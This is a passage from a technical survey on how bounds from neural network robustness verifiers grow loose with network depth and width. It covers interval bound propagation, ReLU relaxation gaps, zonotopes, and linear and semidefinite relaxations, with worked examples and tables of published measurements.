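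Each added layer of width d multiplies the excess by about √(2d/π), the same rate as for random orthogonal layers. In each hidden layer, the correct box depends on a signed sum of d terms, which grows like √d, while IBP uses an unsigned sum, which grows like d.

For a fixed number of layers, the excess is a power of the width, d^((L−1)/2). Doubling the width of all six hidden layers in the seven-layer network makes the excess 8 times larger. Doubling the number of layers to 14 makes it about 580 million times larger, even though this adds fewer weights. If a network must be verified with IBP, making it wider loosens the bounds much less than making it deeper, at least before training.

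### The effect of ReLUs

Mao and colleagues extended the two-layer formula to networks with a ReLU, for input boxes so small that no neuron changes sign. With random weights, each hidden neuron is active with probability ½. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so about half of the paths disappear. This halves the IBP radius but reduces the correct radius only by a factor of √2, because a signed sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. In wide layers, τ is therefore about √2 times as large as in the linear network, or 0.079 for 500 hidden neurons.

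In simulations, this factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to the theoretical 1.414. The convolutional network does not fully satisfy the assumptions of the proof.

Their result covers two layers, but the argument also works for deeper networks with Gaussian weights. Whatever the earlier layers do, flipping the signs of all the weights into a neuron switches it between active and inactive without changing their absolute values. Each wide hidden layer therefore multiplies the network's τ by about √2·τ(d). For seven layers of width 500, the network's τ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the IBP box is about 4 million times too wide, compared with 32 million without ReLUs. τ still declines exponentially with depth, but more slowly than it does without ReLUs.

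### Measurements on untrained networks

Mao and colleagues also measured τ in untrained versions of CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 images, with and without ReLUs, as they varied the width and number of layers. In both versions, τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts. This is useful evidence because convolutional layers share weights between positions, so their paths are not all independent.

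*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) contains an earlier comparison on random networks with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. The experiments used 2, 10 or 20 inputs, with perturbations between 0.05 and 0.25, and estimated the true set of outputs by random sampling. The IBP boxes were too large to draw in the same plots, so the paper lists them in tables. The formula above predicts an excess of about 1,000 for these hidden layers when the input box is very small. This prediction does not depend on the number of inputs or the variance of the weights.

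### Stable boxes with the same tightness

Since the difference gain is proportional to the size of the weights, smaller weights can bring it down to 1. Shi and colleagues propose Gaussian weights with standard deviation

σ = √(2π)/n

and call this IBP initialization. The average absolute weight is then σ·√(2/π) = 2/n, and multiplying by n/2 gives exactly 1. They measured gains between 1.00 and 1.01 in the seven-layer network. In the example above, the expected width of the logit intervals falls from about 27,000 to 0.03. That is still twice the width of the input intervals, because the first layer has no ReLU before it.

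None of this reduces the relative excess, because rescaling a layer leaves τ unchanged. Mao and colleagues point out that the weight variance does not appear in their formulas, so rescaling Gaussian weights cannot improve tightness at initialization.

The new weights weaken the network's actual response to its inputs. They are √(π/n) times the size of Gaussian Kaiming weights, which keep the typical size of the neurons' values constant. For a fan-in of 576, this factor is about 1/14. At each layer the IBP boxes keep their width, while the values inside them, and the differences between the values for different inputs, shrink by this factor. After several layers the network's output hardly depends on its input. Shi and colleagues mention that the smaller variance of the outputs may also harm the early phase of certified training, when the perturbations are still small and the training is close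 to ordinary training.

Mao and colleagues measured the effects of depth and width in networks with IBP initialization. As they added layers, τ fell exponentially, but the training loss computed from IBP bounds improved slightly. As they widened the layers, τ fell polynomially and the loss stayed almost constant. A well-behaved loss at the start of training is therefore not evidence that the bounds are close to the true range, though it is still valuable for certified training, which has to compute its loss from those bounds.

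### Residual networks and transformers

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. IBP adds the widths of their boxes, so a layer with a gain of g has a growth factor of g + 1. Shi and colleagues show that even with their initialization, box width doubles at every residual connection, regardless of fan-in. Twenty connections would make the boxes about a million times wider. Halving the weights after each connection removes the factor of 2.

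As before, this rescaling doesn't affect τ. IBP also doesn't account for the relation between a layer's input and output when it adds them. If x has width 1 and the layer computes −x/2, the sum is x/2, which has width 0.5. IBP adds the widths 1 and 0.5 to get 1.5, which is three times too wide.

The derivation of the difference gain does not apply to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. If each value lies in [−r, r], IBP puts the product in [−r², r²], so doubling the incoming width quadruples the outgoing width, which no constant gain can describe. Attention then applies the softmax function, which turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight's interval is therefore at most 1 wide, but an interval from 0 to 1 gives no information about where the network directs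 its attention. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed linear bounds for these products and obtained much tighter results than IBP. They also found that standard layer normalization, another component of transformers, loosens certified bounds.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero, the division can make the intervals extremely wide. But the normalized values have mean zero and their squares add up to at most d, the number of entries, so no entry can exceed √(d−1) in absolute value. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this fact to limit the width of each interval after normalization to 2|γ|√(d−1), where γ is a learned scaling factor. The limit holds at any depth and for any size of perturbation.

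For d = 768 and γ = 1, the limit is about 55. A box that reaches this limit in every coordinate contains every vector the normalization could produce, so it carries no information about the particular input set. The limit keeps Δ from exploding, but τ can still approach zero, and box widths can still grow between normalizations.

Linear relaxations lose precision on attention too. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) found that CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times a prediction made by adding up the errors from separately bounding each elementary operation, such as an exponential or a product. These results help locate sources of looseness in transformers, but they don't give a growth rate for random weights, as the formulas for feed-forward networks do.

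### Where trained weights depart from the theory

The derivations use three properties of random weights, and training can break all of them. The difference gain requires a layer's weights to be independent of the intervals that enter it. Boxes grow faster than predicted if training puts large weights on wide intervals, and more slowly if it puts them on narrow ones. The factor ½ for the ReLU requires symmetry. When most neurons are inactive, for example, the average width falls by more than half. Shi and colleagues note that even one training step makes the values in a layer dependent on each other.

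Dependence between layers does not necessarily make IBP tighter. Mao and colleagues analyze a linear network that compresses d values into k and then reconstructs them, using a random orthogonal matrix for the first step and its transpose for the second, so the first layer completely determines the second. For large d, the IBP radius is about 2k/π times the input radius, while the correct radius grows only like √k. For k = 100, the factors are about 64 and 8. The ratio of the IBP radius to the correct radius is τ(k), the same as for two independent Gaussian layers.

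The zero-mean assumption matters more for how τ depends on width. If the weights have a positive mean m, each path through a two-layer linear network contributes m² on average, and these contributions add up instead of canceling. When the network is wide, the correct radius and the IBP radius then both grow in proportion to d, and τ levels off at (m/E|W|)². For Gaussian weights whose mean equals their standard deviation, this limit is 0.73.

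## How ReLU relaxation error is created and carried to later layers

Linear relaxation keeps the relations between neurons that IBP discards, so it is exact on a network without activation functions. Its errors come from unstable ReLUs, where two straight lines have to enclose the ReLU's bent graph. The error at one neuron may be small, but later layers can amplify it, and it can loosen bounds enough that stable neurons appear unstable, which introduces new errors.

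### The gap at a single neuron

Take a neuron whose input z has the pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. The upper line of the triangle runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) with slope s = u/(u − l). Left of zero, the ReLU stays flat while the line climbs, so the distance between them grows. Right of zero, the ReLU climbs faster than the line and catches up with it at u. The triangle is therefore tallest at z = 0, where the ReLU is zero and the line has the height

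g = −lu/(u − l)

The gap g depends on the width of the interval [l, u] and on where zero falls inside it. If p is the share of the interval above zero, then g = p(1 − p)(u − l). For a given width, the gap is largest when zero is in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the width. The gap is always between half the distance from zero to the nearer end and the full distance.

| Pre-activation bounds | Width | Gap |
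|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | 8 | 2 |
| [−8, 8] | 16 | 4 |
| [−2, 18] | 20 | 1.8 |
| [−0.1, 19.9] | 20 | 0.1 |

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the intervals [−4, 4] and [−2, 18] to show that a neuron with much wider bounds can have the smaller gap. The paper also notes that the error at a particular input can be smaller than the gap. For [−2, 18], the upper line is 1.8 above the ReLU at z = 0 but only 1 above it at z = 8.

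Loosening both bounds of an unstable neuron by δ increases the gap by at least δ/2 and at most δ. Moving the bound nearer to zero has the larger effect. For the interval [−0.1, 19.9], moving the lower bound down by 0.1 almost doubles the gap, while moving the upper bound up by 0.1 hardly changes it.

Relaxation error shrinks faster for smooth activation functions than for ReLU as a neuron's interval narrows, because a straight line closely fits a short piece of a smooth curve. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) find that in networks with polynomial activation functions, halving a neuron's interval cuts the distance between its two bounding lines to about a quarter. For a ReLU, halving both l and u only halves that distance.

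Fast methods also have to choose a single lower line, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The distance between the upper and lower lines is then α|l| at the left end and (1 − α)u at the right end. The larger of these distances is smallest when the two are equal, at α = s, where the lines are parallel and g apart everywhere. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) defines the relaxation gap as the largest vertical distance between the two lines, so parallel lines have the smallest possible gap.

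CROWN instead minimizes the area between the lines, which gives the lower line a slope of 0 or 1. For the interval [−2, 18], this raises the largest distance between the lines from 1.8 to 2 but reduces the area from 36 to 20. Neither criterion guarantees the best result for the whole network. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that the lines with the smallest area may not give the tightest bound on the output. Methods such as α-CROWN therefore adjust the slopes to improve the output bound directly.

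### Adding up the gaps

Parallel lines make it easy to follow an error through the network. The output of each ReLU is

h = sz + e

where e is an unknown error between 0 and g. Stable neurons fit the same formula with g = 0, and with s = 1 if they are active or s = 0 if they are inactive. Replacing every ReLU in this way turns the network into an affine function of its inputs and errors. With two hidden layers, the output is

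W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂e₁ + W₃e₂ + a constant

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the slopes, and e₁ and e₂ are vectors that hold the errors.

Each error has a fixed coefficient, the sum over all paths from its neuron to the output of the product of the later weights and slopes. To get an upper bound U(x), the verifier sets an error to g if its coefficient is positive and to 0 if it is negative. For the lower bound L(x), it does the opposite. The terms with x are the same in both bounds, so the difference between them is

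U − L = |W₃D₂W₂|g₁ + |W₃|g₂

where g₁ and g₂ hold the gaps of the two layers. A deeper network has one such term for each hidden layer.

In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) uses this sum to derive a limit on the error of the final bounds. The computed minimum of an output is at most U − L below the true minimum, and the computed maximum is at most U − L above the true maximum. The limit on the minimum holds because, at the input where L is smallest, the network's output is at least the true minimum and L is at most U − L below that output. The result requires parallel lines at every neuron and sound pre-activation bounds, and it also holds for activation functions other than ReLU.

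Albool and Shoukry prove the same formula for U − L in their polynomial networks. They use it to assign each neuron a share of the looseness, equal to its gap times the absolute value of its coefficient. A neuron with a large gap may therefore add little looseness if its output barely affects the later layers.

The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. For a single ReLU, Tang shows that the computed maximum is always exact, because the upper line touches the ReLU at u. The full triangle is also tighter than parallel lines, because its lower boundary is the ReLU itself. With the triangle, only neurons with positive output weights can add error to the computed maximum of a network with one hidden layer, and each adds at most its weight times its gap. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) also proves a neuron-by-neuron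 limit for this case, but it is looser and includes terms for negative weights.

### Why IBP amplifies an error more

IBP takes the absolute value of each weight matrix before multiplying. If all later neurons are active, IBP multiplies an excess width after the first hidden layer by |W₃||W₂|. In the sum above, the corresponding factor is |W₃W₂|, so the effects of one neuron's error along positive and negative paths can cancel.

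Suppose two unstable neurons, each with a gap of g, feed into eight layers that each rotate the plane by 45 degrees. Together, the rotations return every point to its original position, so linear relaxation carries a gap of g to each output. But IBP turns the same two intervals of width g into output intervals of width 16g.

The verifier treats errors from different neurons as independent, so they cannot cancel in its bounds. If 100 neurons with a gap of 1 reach the output with coefficients of 0.1 or −0.1, their errors add up to U − L = 10, even if no input produces all the worst errors at once. A wider layer can have more unstable neurons, and each adds a term to this sum.

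Tang also describes IBP as a relaxation with parallel lines, with both lines horizontal. All the slopes are then zero, so the coefficients of errors in earlier layers become zero. The only term left in the formula for U − L is the last hidden layer's interval widths multiplied by |W₃|. Those widths already contain the excess from all earlier layers.

A more general limit on the error does not require parallel lines. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) considers an approximation that replaces each layer of a network with a similar one. It bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs by multiplying the largest error in each layer by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers and adding the results. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If distance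 is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, an affine layer's constant is the largest row sum of |W|. This method therefore ignores cancellation between layers, as IBP does. Each 45-degree rotation has a constant of √2, so eight of them again give a factor of 16.

### A neuron that only appears unstable

Loose pre-activation bounds can make a verifier relax a stable neuron. To see what this costs, we can reuse the first layer of the two-input network that introduced IBP and the triangle. As before, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]. Let

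- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z = 2.5 − a − b

Suppose a third neuron computes c = ReLU(z). The sum a + b is at most 2, so the true minimum of z is 0.5. The third neuron is therefore always active, and c = z on the whole input box.

The first two neurons have bounds of [−2, 2], so each has a gap of 1. The triangle relaxation allows a + b to reach 3, which gives z a lower bound of −0.5. IBP allows the sum to reach 4, which gives a lower bound of −1.5. All three methods give the correct maximum of 2.5. With the triangle bounds of [−0.5, 2.5], the third neuron appears unstable and adds a gap of 0.5 × 2.5/3, or about 0.42. With the IBP bounds, its gap is about 0.94.

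To see the effect on later layers, let the second layer also pass on a and b unchanged, which is possible because they are never negative. Let the output be y = c + a + b. Since c = 2.5 − a − b, the true output is always 2.5. The table shows the bounds on y from relaxing all the unstable neurons with parallel lines.

| Source of the bounds on z | Bounds on z | Slope for c | Gap for c | Bounds on y |
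|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.5, 2.5] | 1 | 0 | [2.5, 2.5] |
| Triangle | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.83 | 0.42 | [1.92, 3.00] |
| IBP | [−1.5, 2.5] | 0.63 | 0.94 | [1.19, 3.63] |

The apparent instability adds the third neuron's gap and changes that neuron's slope from 1 to 5/6. With a slope of 1, a and b would cancel in the output, along with their errors. With a slope of 5/6, one-sixth of a + b remains, so this later layer lets through earlier errors that should have cancelled. The first two neurons each contribute 1/6 to U − L, for a total of 0.42 + 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.75.

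Even so, linear relaxation with poor pre-activation bounds is better here than using IBP throughout, which puts y in [0, 6.5].

### How the errors compound

The same effect can repeat in every layer. Salman and colleagues list it among the possible causes of looseness in layer-by-layer relaxations. They explain that a loose bound in an early layer makes later bounds even looser, which can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds that passing loose IBP bounds through the layers makes the relaxation of the whole network much weaker.

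The error summed over layers can grow exponentially when pre-activation bounds are inexact. For comparison, suppose the bounds are exact, every neuron has a gap of g, and the absolute coefficients linking a neuron to any one earlier layer always add up to 1. Each hidden layer then adds at most g to the error, so ten layers add at most 10g.

Suppose the verifier has to use its own bounds. If they are too wide by E on each side, a neuron's gap can be as large as g + E, and this larger gap feeds into every later layer. The limit on the error after successive layers is then g, 3g, 7g, 15g and so on, reaching 1,023g after ten layers. This is a worst case, and the coefficients in a real network are not constant, but it shows why the number of layers can matter far more than the formula for U − L suggests.

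Two things can slow the growth. First, a neuron whose true input range is far from zero can remain stable even when its computed bounds are loose. If the true range is [3, 5], the lower bound can be too low by up to 3 without creating a gap. Second, unstable neurons have slopes below 1, so they shrink errors from earlier layers while adding their own. In the constant-output example, however, the smaller slope prevented a cancellation and made the result worse.

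Better pre-activation bounds take longer to compute. A verifier can compute them by applying linear relaxation to each layer in turn, going back to the input each time. According to Kern and colleagues, the running time then grows with the square of the number of layers. CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work by using IBP for the hidden layers and linear relaxation only for the output, as in the last row of the table.

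Verifiers that use branch and bound must choose again after each split which bounds to tighten, since a smaller subproblem allows tighter bounds in every layer. Zhou and colleagues report that existing implementations usually keep the initial pre-activation bounds and improve only the bound on the output, because hidden neurons vastly outnumber outputs. A stable neuron that appears unstable at the start can therefore keep its unnecessary relaxation gap until the verifier splits on it.

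### The effect of larger perturbations

A larger ε increases the gaps of neurons that are already unstable, and makes more neurons unstable or apparently unstable. If the inputs in the example lie in [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], the lower bounds on z are as follows:

| Method | Lower bound on z | Third neuron appears unstable when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5 − 2ε | ε > 1.25 |
| Triangle | 2.5 − 3ε | ε > 0.83 |
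| IBP | 2.5 − 4ε | ε > 0.625 |

Between 0.625 and 1.25, the neuron is stable but at least one of the two approximate methods has to relax it.

For neurons in the first layer, IBP bounds are exact, so we can write the gap directly in terms of ε. Let w be the neuron's weight vector, and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of its absolute weights. The neuron's input ranges over an interval with some center m and radius R = ε‖w‖₁. If R is at most |m|, the neuron is stable. Otherwise, the gap is

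g = (R² − m²)/(2R)

which approaches R/2 as ε grows. Tang derives this for neurons without a bias and then averages it over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expected error in the neuron's computed minimum is at least

(Φ(εκ) − ½)·‖w‖₂·(εκ − 1/(εκ))

where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector, κ = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This limit is useful only when εκ > 1, since it is otherwise zero or negative.

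The ratio κ measures how evenly a neuron's weight is spread over its inputs. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all d weights have the same absolute value. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the weight vector has length 1, with 3,072 inputs, as for a small color image. With equal absolute weights, κ is about 55 and the expected error is at least 2.68. If only one weight is nonzero, the gap formula gives an expected error of about 0.003. For weight vectors of the same length, a neuron with weight spread over many inputs can start with a much larger error.

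The effect of ε is also clear in measurements. Salman and colleagues tested a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on handwritten digits. They used an attack to find a lower bound on the share of images for which some allowed perturbation causes an error, and two relaxations to find upper bounds. The tighter relaxation used the full triangle and solved a linear program for every neuron to get its pre-activation bounds, while the faster one used a greedy method throughout.

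| ε | Lower limit from attack | Upper limit from linear programs | Upper limit from greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.1% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| 0.03 | 20.4% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

At ε = 0.02, an exact solver with a time limit showed that the true share was at most 13.5%, so loose bounds accounted for at least 12.9 percentage points of the linear programs' 26.4%. At ε = 0.03, the solver's upper limit was 48.7%, so loose bounds accounted for at least 17 points. Errors that the attack missed could explain some of the remaining difference between the limits.

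### When an early error vanishes or explodes

Tang also analyzes what later layers do to an error that arises only in the first layer. The analysis assumes that

- every layer has d inputs and d outputs and no biases
- all weights are positive and equal to 1/d^p, for some number p
- the verifier uses IBP pre-activation bounds and parallel lines

After the first ReLU, all values in the network are zero or positive. Positive weights keep them zero or positive, so every neuron in later layers is stable and adds no relaxation error.

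The interval entering each first-layer neuron has radius ε·d^(1−p), so the gap is at most half of that. Each later layer adds up d copies of the error, each multiplied by 1/d^p, which changes its size by a factor of d^(1−p). After m layers, the error is at most

(ε/2)·d^(m(1−p))

As the number of layers grows, the error tends to zero if p > 1 and grows without bound if p < 1. More precisely, Tang proves that for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and ε > 1/√d, the expected error exceeds any chosen value once the network has enough layers.

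A small change in the weights can move a network from one case to the other. For d = 100, weights of 0.0063 (p = 1.1) give a limit of ε/200 after ten layers. Weights of 0.0158 (p = 0.9) give a limit of 50ε, which is 10,000 times larger.

What Tang calls a phase transition concerns only the absolute size of the error, because the later layers multiply the network's true output range by the same factor as the error. For an input box centered on zero, the true range of each output is [0, M] for some M, and the relaxation gives [−M/2, M]. The computed range is 1.5 times as wide as the true range at every depth, whether the error vanishes or explodes. As with IBP initialization, smaller weights keep the bounds narrow without making them tighter relative to the true range.

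The result applies to a very special network. With mixed signs and biases, later layers can also have unstable neurons, and an early error can partly cancel before it reaches the output. Tang did not obtain positive results for arbitrary or random networks with several layers.

In Tang's network, IBP is exact because all the weights are positive. The parallel relaxation is worse because its lower line drops below zero, although a ReLU's output can't. From this, Tang proves that applying linear relaxation to more layers can make a bound worse. Using IBP for the first layers and starting the linear relaxation from the resulting box can give an arbitrarily tighter bound than relaxing the whole network. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one. Tang's general algorithm, IBP-Lin, does this for the pre-activation bounds in each layer.

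## Growth with depth in linear, zonotope and semidefinite relaxations

IBP boxes grow in deep networks partly because most layers turn a box into a shape that fits loosely inside a new box. A Euclidean ball suits some layers better. It keeps its radius through an orthogonal layer, while an IBP box grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) when the layer width n is large. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so a ball of the same radius still contains all its outputs.

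Suppose every layer has 100 neurons and the input box has radius 1. The smallest ball around this box has radius √100 = 10. After any number of orthogonal layers, each output is within 10 of its value at the center of the box. Without ReLUs, the correct radius stays near 8, so the ball's bound is only slightly loose at every depth, while the IBP radius grows about eightfold with each layer.

### The norm-product bound

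Most weight matrices are not orthogonal. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch the length of a vector, so a ball that contains all the outputs of an L-layer network has the radius

‖W_L‖·…·‖W₁‖ × the radius of the input ball

This norm-product bound grows exponentially with depth if the norms exceed 1. With norms of 1.5, it reaches about 3,300 times the input radius after 20 layers.

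Some of this growth may be excess, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, but each has a norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound that is 4 times too large. IBP is exact here because it uses boxes, which suit layers that scale each coordinate separately, whereas balls suit layers that rotate.

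We can calculate how loose the norm-product bound is for random weights. A large n × n matrix of Gaussian weights with variance 1/n preserves the length of a typical vector but has a spectral norm of about 2. The norm-product bound for ten such layers is therefore about 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The product of the ten matrices has a spectral norm of only about 5.3, so the bound is about 190 times too large. The factor of 2 per layer does not depend on the width, whereas the IBP factor grows like √n.

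### Zonotopes in ReLU networks

Affine arithmetic, which stores sets as zonotopes, loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, where it substitutes a line and an error interval.

Krukowski and colleagues let the slope c of this line vary between 0 and s = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper line. Their formulas give an error interval of width (1 − c)u and a computed output range of [cl, u] for the neuron. A slope of 0 gives the same range as IBP and discards all relations to other neurons. A slope of s makes the lines parallel, which gives the smallest error, but the output range extends furthest below zero. In their experiments, a compromise worked well, and their choice corresponds to a slope of about s². For pre-activation bounds of [−1, 1], parallel lines give an error interval of width 0.5 and an output range of [−0.5, 1], while the compromise gives 0.75 and [−0.25, 1].

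They compared affine arithmetic with IBP on convolutional networks of three sizes. As a reference, they took the smallest box around the outputs for 1,000 random points in the input set. On medium and large networks for handwritten digits, affine arithmetic came close to this reference and IBP was far wider, especially when the networks had not been trained with IBP. Random points rarely come near the worst case in high dimensions, so the true box is probably larger than the reference and closer to the affine arithmetic bounds than the comparison suggests. The measured outputs are probabilities, though, so no interval can be wider than 1. IBP reached this limit at fairly small perturbations, which hides how much its boxes would otherwise have grown with network size.

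### Exponential growth when most neurons are unstable

Being exact on affine layers does not protect zonotopes from exponential growth. Consider a wide layer with Gaussian weights of standard deviation σ, and suppose the bounds on every neuron's input are roughly [−r, r]. With parallel lines, each ReLU halves its input and adds an independent error of radius r/4. The next layer treats these two parts differently:

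- The halved inputs share symbols, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Their radius becomes about (σ√n/2)·r.
- The new errors are independent, so their absolute values add up, as in IBP. Their radius becomes about (nσ√(2/π)/4)·r.

For comparison, the IBP radius becomes (nσ√(2/π)/2)·r, twice the second term. The next table gives the growth factors for Gaussian Kaiming initialization, where σ = √(2/n).

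| Method | Growth per layer | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.56√n | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| Zonotope, slope s² | 0.42√n + 0.35 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Zonotope, parallel lines | 0.28√n + 0.71 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Norm product | 2.83 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In this situation, the growth factor per layer for zonotopes is about half that for boxes, and it also increases with the square root of the width. But over ten layers, the smaller factor makes the bounds about 1,000 times tighter. The norm-product bound grows most slowly in wide layers, though it starts from a larger set.

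The calculation does not apply when the input set is so small that most neurons are stable. Zonotopes are then almost exact, and the rapid growth begins only once accumulated errors make most neurons appear unstable. This can easily happen in practice. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable.

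### Linear and semidefinite programs as layers are added

Relaxations that take more computation can keep more information. A linear program (LP) can use the full triangle at every neuron at once, instead of a single lower line. A semidefinite program (SDP) uses the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. It treats the products of pairs of values as additional variables and arranges them in a matrix. If the entries are products of actual values, the matrix has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The SDP drops the rank condition to make the problem tractable, but still requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. The products link neurons in the same layer and in neighboring layers, which separate triangles cannot do.

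Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, compared the two as they added layers, using networks with 5 inputs, 5 outputs, one to six hidden layers of 10 neurons, and standard normal weights. They computed upper bounds on a combination of the outputs, first for the whole input set and then after splitting it in two.

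| Hidden layers | LP bound | SDP bound | LP ÷ SDP | LP gain from splitting | SDP gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 4.70 | 2.2 | 30.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 46.29 | 2.42 | 19 | 3.0% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 627 | 36.3 | 17 | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 5,229 | 180 | 29 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 37,626 | 629 | 60 | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 326,744 | 3,245 | 101 | 0.0% | 6.0% |

On average, each added layer multiplied the LP bound by 8.0 and the SDP bound by 3.7. Some of this growth is real, because the weights are large enough for the network's own values to grow. Anderson and colleagues do not report the true maxima, but a random layer of this kind stretches a typical vector by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. Five added layers would then account for growth of about 56 times, compared with 32,000 times for the LP bound and 690 times for the SDP bound. This is a rough estimate, especially because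 each row comes from a different random network, and the SDP bound even falls between the first and second rows.

The LP results probably overstate how fast triangle relaxations grow. With these weights, IBP boxes should grow by a factor of about 4 per layer, and a triangle relaxation that uses IBP's pre-activation bounds can never be looser than IBP. The LP bound's average growth factor of 8 therefore suggests that the experiment used looser pre-activation bounds. IBP boxes would grow at almost exactly that rate if the network had no ReLUs to halve their width. The SDP formulation needs no pre-activation bounds, so this problem does not affect it, but its bound still grew almost as fast as IBP's should.

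Anderson and colleagues split the input set for the LP relaxation so that one first-layer neuron is stable in each part. This helped considerably with one hidden layer but made no measurable difference with three or more. They explain that the LP relaxes every neuron independently, so its error compounds quickly with depth. Removing the error at one early neuron therefore barely reduces the total.

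Making the input wider had a much smaller effect on the ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound. In networks with 100 hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, the ratio was between 5 and 8 for every input size from 5 to 100, with no clear trend. With weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it varied between 2 and 12.

### Worst-case error with one hidden layer

Anderson and colleagues also prove limits on the error of both relaxations for a network with one hidden layer. Let a be a neuron's output weight and w its vector of input weights, and let δ be the distance between the input that maximizes the relaxation and the input that maximizes the network. The neuron adds to the error of the LP bound at most

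- a·s·(min(δ‖w‖, u) − l) if a is positive
- |a|·min(δ‖w‖, u) if a is negative

where the norm ‖w‖ depends on how one measures δ. If δ = 0, the first expression becomes the output weight times the relaxation gap, and the second is zero.

The limit for the SDP rests on the assumption that the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 1. A neuron with positive a then adds at most a·q, where q is the largest absolute value that any input can take. The relaxation gap in such a network is at most q/2, so for δ = 0 the limit for the SDP is at least twice the limit for the LP. Yet the SDP bounds were tighter in every experiment, so these limits do not explain the SDP's advantage. Both limits are sums over neurons, so they grow in proportion to the width if the weights and bounds stay the same.

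### Why a second layer loosens the semidefinite relaxation

The SDP can be exact for one hidden layer but usually isn't for two. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, explains this for a variant of the usual problem. In this variant, the task is to find the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of this change.

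In Zhang's geometric picture, the SDP replaces every number with a vector and every product of numbers with an inner product. The number 1 becomes a unit vector e. If all the vectors in the solution point along e or opposite to it, they correspond to ordinary numbers and the bound is exact. If any vector points in another direction, the solution does not correspond to any real input and the bound may be too low.

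For a single ReLU with x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the output has to be at least 0.7, so the input has to increase by 1.7. Zhang proves that for this x̂ and ẑ, the SDP is loose only if 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1, so here it gives exactly 1.7. Adding a second ReLU after the first does not change this output, which is already non-negative, but by Zhang's formulas the SDP bound falls to 1.61.

To see why, let the vector h stand for the output of the first ReLU, and let θ be its angle to e. The size of the required change is

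‖h‖ + |x̂|·cos θ

Tilting h makes the second term smaller, but h may have to be longer to satisfy the other constraints. With one ReLU, h must lie in a ball of radius ρ around the target. The shortest vector in this ball points along e, and the length added by any tilt outweighs the reduction in the second term. With two ReLUs, the ball constrains only the output of the second. The constraint on h is weaker, and its boundary is a hyperbola, along which the length increases more slowly. In the example, the best tilt is about 49 degrees, which increases the length of h from 0.7 to 0.95 but reduces cos θ from 1 to 0.65.

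Zhang tested this on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with 1,000 problems for each setting. The SDP was exact in 100% of cases with only the first layer, and in none with two or more layers. The test did not measure how loose the bounds were, and a bound that narrowly misses the exact value may still be tight enough for a proof. However, Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that the excess can become large after several layers.

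### Exact sets

A verifier can avoid all relaxation error by splitting the input set until every neuron is stable on every part. For one hidden layer of n neurons, Anderson and colleagues prove that 2ⁿ parts are enough to make the LP exact. Exact set methods split layer by layer, storing a list of polytopes (sets with flat sides) and cutting a polytope in two wherever a neuron's input changes sign. The result is exact at any depth, but the list can grow exponentially.

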